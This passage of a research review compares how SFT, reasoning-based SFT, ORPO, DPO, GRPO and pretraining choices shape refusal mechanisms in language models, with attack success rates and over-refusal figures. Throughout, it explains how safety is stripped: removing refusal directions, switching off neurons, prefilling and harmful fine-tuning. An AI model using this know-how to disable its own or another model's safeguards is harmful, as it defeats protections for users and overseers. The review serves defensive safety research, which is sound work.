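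Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations in all 13 chat models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. They classify the Llama and Gemma models as aligned by preference optimisation and the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, so refusal depended on one direction under both approaches.

After the refusal direction was removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama therefore appeared more resistant than Qwen only when the models had their default system prompts.

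Post-training shapes the refusal direction, so the training method could matter. Du (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's refusal direction had limited effect in the post-trained model.

### Many directions with similar effects

Refusal can involve several directions even when one is enough to control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information and requests that only a human could fulfil. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

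Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For example, one made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say it was confused. Steering this strong limits how much refusal rates can differ, but the weaker directions in Llama and Qwen also produced similar refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

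Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Removing the best direction from a single category stopped 73.5% of refusals in Qwen, 39.1% in Llama and 14.1% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small set shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or topic.

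A difference in direction between two training methods may therefore reflect only how the models word their refusals, rather than a stronger refusal mechanism in one of them.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause a behaviour. To study refusal, researchers take a harmful prompt and a harmless one and follow four steps:

1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and record how strongly it favours a refusing token over a complying one.
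2. Run it on the harmless prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the harmful prompt again, but replace the activation of one part with the stored one.
4. Measure how far the preference moves towards that of the harmless run.

If $L$ is the preference for refusing, the effect of the replaced part is

$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

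Suppose $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If patching one part lowers $L$ from 4 to 2, that part's effect is $(2-4)/(-4-4)=0.25$. An effect of 1 means the patch moved $L$ all the way to its value on the harmless prompt. A negative effect means the patch raised $L$, so the part had been reducing the preference for refusal.

The replaced part can be a whole layer or a single component. The main components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Unlike attention heads, MLPs process each token separately.

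### What SFT, reasoning and ORPO built

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues applied these methods to the nine models whose behaviour they had compared, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They first patched whole layers, then the MLPs and the most promising attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects. As in the behavioural comparison, ORPO used different safety data from the two SFT versions.

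In all three model families, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the length of the direction relative to the size of the activations peaked in the middle to late layers after SFT and ORPO but rose gradually after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, this relative length was high in two separate groups of layers after SFT with reasoning and peaked unusually late after ORPO.

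The table shows which components mattered most. Positive effects supported refusal and negative ones worked against it.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
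| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers, supporting refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the attention head with the largest causal effect after SFT worked against refusal, like the heads behind the "refusal cliff" in reasoning models. It also worked against refusal in the other two versions, but more weakly, with effects of −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. In those versions, MLPs accounted for a larger share of the causal effect.

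Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning consistently produces a distinct mechanism dominated by MLPs, but the evidence for a common mechanism across models is mixed. The most influential MLP supported refusal in Llama but worked against it in Gemma and Qwen, and Qwen relied mainly on MLPs regardless of the training method.

The reasoning models' directions may also differ from the others for a simpler reason. The Gemma and Qwen versions wrote out their reasoning before answering any request. If the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, those models were about to start reasoning, while the others were about to refuse or comply. This explanation fits Llama less well, because in its published examples it refused some direct requests without visible reasoning.

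The measurements vary somewhat. When the researchers ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Resampling the prompts left the ranking of components fairly stable in Qwen but much less stable in Gemma after SFT or ORPO, where many components had similar effects. Resampling doesn't measure how much the mechanism would change if someone retrained the model with a different random seed.

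### What happened when the researchers steered refusal

Nguyen and colleagues then added the refusal direction to the models' activations to test whether this could make the models safer without harming their abilities. In Llama, it sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test used in the behavioural comparison. The SFT version's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a steering strength of 5 and to 0% at 10. At a strength of 10, accuracy also fell from 31.5% to 4.0% for the version trained using SFT with reasoning and from 28.5% to 0% for the ORPO version.

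A score of 0% is far worse than guessing, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. The researchers suggest that safety and knowledge share components in Llama, but the steering may instead have been too strong for this model. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 for a Llama-3 model and 100 for Gemma-2-9B to get similar refusal rates, so the same strength can have very different effects in the two families.

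The researchers compared steering Gemma and Qwen at the layers where the refusal direction was longest with steering them at the layers where patching had the largest effect. The table shows the change as steering strength rose from 0 to 20. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Longest direction: ASR | Longest direction: MMLU | Largest effect: ASR | Largest effect: MMLU |
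|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering at the layers where the direction was longest usually reduced ASR more than steering at the layers with the largest effect, but in Qwen it also greatly reduced general ability. Qwen's ORPO version became about equally safe with either set of layers, and it kept its general ability when steered at those with the largest effect. In Qwen after SFT with reasoning, the two sets were the same, and steering lowered ASR only from 32.4% to 30.8%. Reasoning therefore made refusal easier to strengthen in Gemma but not in Qwen.

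Steering a model at strength zero should leave it unchanged, but the ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% on MMLU in one test at that strength and 57.0% in the other. The researchers attribute such differences to the code that intervenes in the model. Each steering result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

Steering in the opposite direction reduced over-refusal. In Gemma's ORPO version, refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while ASR rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Changing a single attention head instead slightly increased over-refusal in the same model and caused Llama's SFT version to start repeating a single word.

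### Must developers choose between spread, ability and correctability?

Nguyen and colleagues propose that safe refusal should be spread over many components, possible to strengthen without harming general ability, and correctable with small, local edits. They report that none of the three methods provides all three properties, and call this a trilemma.

Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, each trained once by each method, can't establish a general conflict between these properties. The evidence on local edits is especially limited. The researchers edited single heads in only three of the nine trained models (Llama after SFT, and Gemma after SFT and ORPO), none of which was trained on reasoning. They didn't edit single MLPs, even though MLPs mattered most in many of the models.

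They also fault ORPO for over-refusal, but that is a different problem from losing ability under steering. After ORPO, Gemma's refusal was spread out and the model kept its ability when steered, so it arguably had two of the properties. The results from these nine models don't show that gaining one property causes a model to lose another.

### What is known about DPO and online RL?

Nguyen and colleagues excluded online RL because the model generates its own training data, so they could not have matched the data between methods. No comparable study has tested PPO or GRPO. Kim and colleagues report that TARS models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts better internally, but recognising harm is only one part of refusing.

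In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tracked the refusal direction through the published training stages of OLMo-2-1B: the base model, SFT, DPO, RL and the final model. The model had a direction that controlled refusal after SFT, and the directions after later stages pointed nearly the same way. All four trained versions refused nearly all of the 60 harmful test prompts. Removing the direction reduced refusals more after the later stages than after SFT, so DPO and RL evidently didn't make refusal less dependent on it.

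This is useful evidence about a typical sequence of training stages, but it can't isolate the effect of RL because each stage also used different data and started from the previous stage's model. The RL stage used automatically checkable rewards, which usually come from tasks such as mathematics, so RL that rewards refusals might have a different effect.

Experiments that remove the refusal direction also need a control that removes random directions. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), removing the refusal direction at one layer of a DPO-trained Tulu-3-8B model stopped every refusal in a 20-item test. Removing random directions at the same layer stopped 88% of refusals, so most of the effect didn't depend on choosing the refusal direction.

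Older studies examined what DPO changes inside a model, though mainly for toxic language. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, attributed DPO's effect to weaker activation of a few MLP vectors that promote toxic text. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found this explanation incomplete.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT, DPO and unlearning (training a model to lose a behaviour) on artificial data. All three made small changes to MLP weights that mapped unsafe inputs close to zero. Jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the model processed them as if they were safe. This suggests that different objectives can produce much the same mechanism, but the study predates today's reasoning models and didn't include online RL.

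### Does spreading refusal out make it harder to remove?

Spreading refusal over many components doesn't necessarily make it harder to defeat. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, refusal was spread evenly in Gemma after both SFT and ORPO, yet disguises such as role-play succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time after SFT and never after ORPO. They used only 60 prompts per type of attack, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance, and how widely refusal is spread can't explain it.

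Labunets tested the idea more directly by varying how refusals begin. When SFT teaches a model to start with token $r$, it pushes the final layer's activation in the direction

$$\mathbf{w}_r-\sum_k p_k\mathbf{w}_k$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the model's output vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is that token's current probability. If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is always the same, so the training examples push in similar directions. More varied openings spread the pushes out.

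Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the models once each refused about 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the changes in activations pointed in more directions, and removing a single direction reduced refusals less. But the study didn't test removing several directions at once, the natural way to attack a mechanism known to use several.

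The same calculation applies to online RL, because rewarding a refusal also makes its first token more likely. RL should concentrate refusal similarly if the model's own refusals all begin the same way, as nearly all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's did.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, come closest to testing whether a deliberately spread-out mechanism resists removal. Their training repeats three steps, normally ten times:

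1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt.
3. Train the model by SFT to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The model has to find a new way to refuse in each round. In a control version, the researchers removed only the latest direction, so the model could reuse earlier ones.

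Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B model raised its ASR only from 0% to 1%, but in the control version ASR rose from 0% to 97%. Both versions had learned several directions that could cause refusal, but only the full method had taught the model to refuse without them.

That test used the same directions that the model had learned to do without. A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction and remove it. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The researchers found the direction either by comparing average activations or by optimisation, an approach from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). "Recovery examples" means SFT on interrupted harmful answers, as in Qi and colleagues' training. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse with one direction removed.

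| Training | ASR, average-based direction removed | ASR, optimised direction removed | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Recovery examples | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed training | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Fail-closed training made refusal much harder to remove, although a newly found direction still broke it in 17% of cases. Training on recovery examples did about as well on this model without deliberately creating backup directions, but it made the model refuse most of the harmless questions. Recovery examples were also much less effective in Gemma-2-9B, where the attack success rate with the average-based direction removed was still 42.5%, compared with 0% after fail-closed training.

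The comparison on harmless questions somewhat favours fail-closed training, because its training data included 200 other XSTest questions. Coalson and Hong removed the newly found directions one at a time, but an attacker could repeat the search and remove several.

Attackers can also remove refusal by switching off individual neurons, and the method made this harder to do without damaging the model's other abilities. In three of the four original models tested, the attack success rate reached at least 85% while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, reaching that rate reduced accuracy by about 19%.

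The average attack success rate was 1.6% across six kinds of jailbreak and five models. The jailbreaks weakened some of the refusal directions in Llama-3-8B but left others active, which supports the case for backup mechanisms. However, a method that trained models to resist disturbed activations did nearly as well, at 2.1%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Prefilling exposed a limit of this redundancy. Across the five models, fail-closed training reduced the average attack success rate under prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate after training was at or below 5.5% for the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B had refused almost perfectly with ten directions removed, so its refusal had many backups at the start of an answer, but evidently not after a harmful answer had begun.

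Coalson and Hong do not report testing whether the added safety survives later fine-tuning, and they did not study reasoning models. They trained only with SFT, so refusal can become more redundant without switching to preference optimisation or RL. Whether online RL produces this redundancy by itself remains untested.

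## Is it the method, or the data and the starting model?

Changing the training method usually changes the training data too, and the same training can affect two starting models differently. When researchers keep the method fixed and change only the answers in the training data or the model's earlier training, they find differences as large as many of those between methods.

Differences in training data could look like effects of the method. When Jia and colleagues compared SFT with RL on the same prompts, the SFT model learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and the RL model learned from its own. The TARS comparison had the same imbalance. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the ORPO models were trained on almost three times as many safety examples as the SFT models. RL also samples several answers to each prompt, so it usually trains on more varied answers than SFT does.

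### Stock refusals and arbitrary strings

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, kept the training method fixed and changed the content of the safe answers. They suspected that models easily lose stock refusals because such refusals hardly depend on the request and are unlike the models' other writing.

Two chat models did rely heavily on stock phrases. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses to ordinary instructions and over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information".

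The researchers then computed gradients for several kinds of safe answer, using a Llama-3-8B model and four harmful prompts. The gradient shows how training on an answer would change the model's weights, and they computed it only for the output layer. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each gradient and the gradient for a stock refusal.

| Safe answer | Loss | Size of gradient | Cosine with stock refusal |
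|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response to each prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

By this measure, learning a stock refusal resembles learning an arbitrary string. In a training run, the model also learned within about 100 steps to give either a stock refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence almost perfectly, even on new harmful prompts.

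The size of the gradient partly follows from the form of the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the gradient for the output weights $W$ is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mathbf{p}_t-\mathbf{e}_{y_t})\,\mathbf{h}_t^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ holds the model's predicted probabilities, $\mathbf{e}_{y_t}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the final activation. Unlikely tokens add large terms. If every prompt has the same short answer, those terms point in similar directions and add up, while the terms from long, varied answers partly cancel. Any short, surprising string would therefore produce a large gradient, which doesn't by itself show that the model will lose the behaviour easily.

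### Do natural refusals last longer?

To test that directly, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models with SFT on 9,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. The safe answers were stock refusals, a chat model's usual answers, or natural responses in which a chat model analysed why the request was harmful. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

The table shows the share of harmful responses on AdvBench before and after this fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of the model's safety remained, calculated by dividing the share of non-harmful responses after fine-tuning by the share before. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

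| Model and safety data | Safe answers | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | Rise, in points | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 | 50% |
| | Chat model's usual | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 | 68% |
| | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 | 18% |
| | Chat model's usual | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 | 33% |
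| | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | Stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 | 35% |
| | Chat model's usual | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 50% |
| | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 | 61% |

Every model was safest after fine-tuning when its safety training had used natural responses, with harmful rates 16 to 19 points lower than with stock refusals. But natural responses had also made the models safer before fine-tuning. On Mistral, fine-tuning raised the harmful rate by about 60 points with either kind of answer, and on Qwen the rate rose more with natural responses. Llama was the only model whose harmful rate clearly rose less with natural responses. The chat models' usual answers led to the smallest rise on both Qwen and Mistral.

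A rise in percentage points can mislead too, because a model that is already unsafe has little safety left to lose. In another version, the researchers trained Llama on stock refusals that followed the start of a harmful answer, and its harmful rate rose by less than five points, but only because it had started at 77.4%. Natural responses preserved a larger share of safety than stock refusals on all three models. The evidence that natural responses leave a model safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they slow the loss of safety.

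The natural responses also gave the models more safety text to learn from. For Llama, they averaged 117 words, compared with 36 for responses produced without first weakening the chat model's tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and closeness to the model's usual writing. They also found that when they kept 1,000 safety examples but used fewer ordinary examples, safety lasted better but the models became less useful.

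Two further tests on Llama support the case for natural responses. Fine-tuning on school mathematics cut the share of harmful requests refused from 67.7% to 34.2% in the model trained on natural responses, and from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model trained on stock refusals. Before this fine-tuning, the two models refused similar shares of harmless XSTest questions (9.6% and 9.2%), so the natural responses hadn't simply made the model refuse everything.

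### Choosing among a model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO, comparing a dataset's ready-made preference pairs with pairs chosen from 50 answers the model had written to each prompt. When the models were then fine-tuned on Alpaca, all three had a lower harmful rate if the pairs came from their own answers, but only by 2 to 4 points.

A separate test on Alpaca-7B is a fairer measure of how long safety lasts, because the models started out about equally safe. Every preferred answer came from the same pool of the model's safe answers, and only the way of choosing among them differed. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model.

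| Preferred answer | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% | 43.8 |
| Chosen by safety and helpfulness | 13.3% | 60.8% | 47.5 |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% | 49.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% | 52.9 |

Safety lasted longest when the model was trained on the answers it was already most likely to give. The paper's own selection rule, based on safety and helpfulness, preserved safety no better than random choice after the fine-tuning. Perplexity only loosely predicted the loss of safety in the SFT experiments, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting and 0.28 across the pooled settings.

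If a model retains safe behavior better when it learns from answers close to its own, RL has a built-in advantage, since it trains on the model's own answers. But RL doesn't guarantee varied answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with RL and still began 96% of its refusals in one of two ways.

### The same training after different pretraining

Two models can also look equally safe but react differently to the same training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft answers with criticism of them. They then gave all six copies the same SFT, which included examples of refusals.

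After SFT, the copy whose pretraining ended on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the one whose pretraining ended on safety text refused 88.2%. The two also scored about the same on general ability and following instructions. The researchers then gave both copies further non-safety training, either DPO on general preferences or GRPO on arithmetic. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell.

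| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, general preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO, number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The DPO and GRPO rows show how a comparison of methods could go wrong. Someone who tested DPO on the first copy and GRPO for common divisors on the second would find a gap of 26 points, but 10.8 of those points would come from the pretraining text, even though the copies had looked alike after SFT. The rows also don't show that GRPO is gentler, because the tasks differed.

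The safety text worked better when it came last. The researchers gave two more copies of the model the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. After DPO, refusals of XSTest's harmful questions fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 when it came first. A collection that included model specs and discussions of alignment, the most explicit text about how AI should behave, contained more refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

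The effect shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of pretraining. Under DPO, the text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when the researchers added it after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Modern models usually train on trillions of tokens, so this amount of safety text might not matter for them. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were, so the copy that kept more of its refusals was not clearly safer.

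### Other evidence from pretraining

Larger changes to pretraining can have larger effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the text was generated documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. All the models then went through identical SFT and DPO, and had to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about deception, seeking power and similar risks. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents.

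The documents covered situations like those in these questions, so the models may partly have learned the answers. However, the base models also improved on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. The documents also worked when added late. In a comparison of timings, the rate of bad choices after SFT and DPO was 13.2% with documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% with documents only in the last 1% of base-model training.

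Extra documents about AIs behaving badly raised the base model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but after SFT and DPO this model behaved better than the ordinary one. A base model's behaviour therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to safety training. Each result comes from a single training run, and Tice and colleagues didn't test RL. OpenAI used RL in its similar experiment and found no significant difference on agentic tests.

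*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when safety text first appeared in the pretraining of 1.7-billion-parameter models. With ordinary sampling, the models given safety text from a fifth of the way through stayed safest after fine-tuning on mathematics. Models given it later also got less of it in total, but the amount alone can't explain the result, because the models given the most weren't the safest.

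Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave the same safety training to two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on ordinary text and the other on text rewritten for safety. After both were fine-tuned on school mathematics, attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.6% to 14.2% for the ordinary model and only from 0.2% to 0.8% for the safety-pretrained model. But the safety-pretrained model was also much less capable, scoring 26.6% on a four-choice knowledge test, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have been less able to write a useful harmful answer.

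Comparing methods on copies of one starting model keeps differences in pretraining from giving one method an advantage, but the same method might not do best on another model. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, DPO was safer than KTO on LLaMA-7B but less safe on Qwen2.

### Can SFT have the advantages of RL?

SFT can use some of the features that set RL apart. A developer can have the model write several answers to each prompt and use a scorer to discard the unsafe ones. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did much of this. For harmful prompts, they told each model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted and removed that instruction from the prompts before SFT.

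SFT on its own responses reduced Qwen3-1.7B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 52.7% to 28.7%. SFT on a larger model's responses to prompts from the same dataset reduced them only to 47.3%. It also lowered the average score on four reasoning tests by 3.9 points, compared with 0.5 points for SFT on the model's own responses. Lee and colleagues report that their method made Qwen3-0.6B safer than GRPO did, with similar reasoning ability, in about a seventh of the time.

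This shows that SFT can beat at least one version of GRPO. It doesn't show that the gain over training on the larger model's responses depended on which model wrote them, because the instruction to refuse may have mattered more. In the earlier experiments on copied reasoning, changing only DeepSeek-R1's instructions made the models that learned from it much safer.

Lee and colleagues collected all their responses before training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether responses the model generates during training work better. At every token of its own response, the model learned to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that had been given safety instructions. Compared with SFT on fixed responses, this improved the balance between safety and reasoning by 8.9 points on a 1.5B model, with smaller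 gains on larger models.

The method used no reward, so the gain can't have come from RL's scoring. But the model also learned from the frozen copy's full set of probabilities at each token, which carries more information than a single written answer, and Fu and colleagues chose the most effective of 30 candidate instructions. The frozen copy's corrections were strongest within the first ten tokens and weakened after about the thirtieth. That may help preserve reasoning, but Qi and colleagues linked the same pattern to weakness under prefilling.

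Shang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether safety learned from fresh answers lasts longer. They trained versions of the ordinary 1.7B model to match a teacher's predictions at every token, using text written either by the teacher or by the model itself during training. They then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics.

| Teacher | Who wrote the answers | ASR: before | ASR: after |
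|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary safety training | | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Safety-pretrained | Teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Safety-pretrained | Student, during training | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Safety-trained after ordinary pretraining | Student, during training | 1.8% | 15.8% |

With the safety-pretrained teacher, safety lasted much better when the student wrote the answers. The two versions started out almost equally safe, so the difference in starting levels that complicated Zhang and colleagues' results hardly matters here. The student also kept its general ability, so a loss of ability doesn't explain its safety. But student-written answers gave no lasting benefit with the other teacher, so they weren't enough by themselves.

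The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. The student also lost its safety advantage over the model with ordinary safety training when harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that much of RL's advantage over SFT comes from training on the model's own, varied answers. They don't show that the reward is unimportant, since training still needs a reward or a good teacher to identify which of those answers are worth learning from.

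### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A cleaner test would be to train five copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same scorer and the same number of answers per prompt.

| Version | Answers used for training |
|---|---|
| Teacher SFT | A larger model's safe answers |
| Own-answer SFT | The starting model's own safe answers, collected before training |
| RL-answer SFT | Safe answers sampled from the finished GRPO model |
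| Fresh-answer SFT | The current model's safe answers, sampled throughout training |
| GRPO | All of the current model's answers, with unsafe ones made less likely |

The most informative version is RL-answer SFT, which trains a model on the GRPO model's sampled answers after the scorer has removed any unsafe ones. Training on enough sampled answers pulls a model towards the distribution they came from, as in the SFT step of deliberative alignment. The model would therefore learn to answer the training prompts as the GRPO model does, apart from the removed answers. If the GRPO model still held up better in other situations, its answers to the training prompts alone couldn't explain why.

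If $S$ is a model's safety on one of the three tests of depth, the total gap between GRPO and teacher SFT splits into four parts:

$$S_{\text{GRPO}}-S_{\text{teacher}}=(S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{teacher}})+(S_{\text{RL-answer}}-S_{\text{own}})+(S_{\text{fresh}}-S_{\text{RL-answer}})+(S_{\text{GRPO}}-S_{\text{fresh}})$$

The first part measures the benefit of learning from the model's own answers, and the second measures the benefit of the better answers that RL found. The third compares fresh answers with those from the finished GRPO model, and the fourth measures the effect of making unsafe answers less likely. The split is approximate, because one ingredient may work better when combined with another.

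Before the tests, the five versions would need similar ASR and similar rates of refusing harmless requests. Otherwise, differences in starting safety would again obscure how much safety each version lost. The experiment should also use at least two starting models with different pretraining, and several runs of each. In Lu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, the loss of refusal typically varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so three runs could reveal a 10-point gap but probably not a 2-point gap.

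Hou and colleagues ran part of this experiment on mathematics and found that SFT mostly on an RL-trained model's answers did better than RL itself. No published study appears to have done the same for safety, where the result could differ, particularly under prefilling. GRPO lowers the probability of harmful text that the model writes during training, whereas a model trained by SFT on the RL-trained model's answers never sees such text. If the two models were equally safe in ordinary use but the GRPO model resisted prefilling better, this difference in training would be a likely explanation.

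## How can a safety-removal test mislead?

A safety-removal test can rank two training methods in either order, even when both start from the same model and use the same data. The ranking depends on when researchers measure safety, how they attack it, how often they repeat the attack and what they count as harm.

### Which model lost more safety?

Suppose two copies of a model learn safety by different methods and then go through the same 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table shows invented figures for their ASR over those steps.

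| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 26% | 30% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Model B | 20% | 22% | 24% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Model A loses more of its safety than model B but still ends up safer. A's safe responses fall from 95% to 68%, while B's fall from 80% to 65%. A's attack success rate therefore rises by 27 points and B's by 15. A also keeps a smaller share of its original safe responses, 72% compared with 81% for B.

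Counting the steps until ASR reaches a fixed level doesn't show which model better resists safety removal, because the answer depends on the level. A reaches 25% within the first 100 steps and B takes more than 200, but only B reaches 33% before fine-tuning ends. If the limit is 15%, B is already at or above it before fine-tuning starts.

*TamperTest*, a framework for such tests, monitors the model throughout fine-tuning and summarises the result in a "tamper resistance integral". A summary of the whole curve uses more of the evidence than two measurements can, but it may still mix a model's starting safety with its loss of safety. In the invented example, B does slightly better on a simple average over the run, at 26.3% against 27.5%.

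A company choosing which model to let customers fine-tune should care most about the final level. By that standard, the DPO models that Guan and colleagues fine-tuned did best, even though their level rose the most, as model A's did. To show that one method's safety lasts longer, researchers need to compare models that start equally safe. They could do this by saving copies of each model throughout its safety training and comparing a copy of each with similar ASR and over-refusal.

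### Safety that was already there

If every method starts from the same chat model, the developer's own safety training may also account for some of the safe behavior that survives the test. The effect of that earlier training is hard to predict. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. They scored responses for harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a response complies and how specific and convincing it is.

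After malicious attacks, chat versions of Qwen3 generally scored lower than base versions (0.76 against 0.84 for the 4B model, for example). Chat versions of Llama 3 generally scored higher than base versions, though only slightly at 3B and 8B. Llama's base and chat versions refused about equally often, so the chat versions probably scored higher because their harmful answers were better written. A base model is therefore a cleaner starting point for testing what a safety method adds.

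### Twenty passes or seventy-five?

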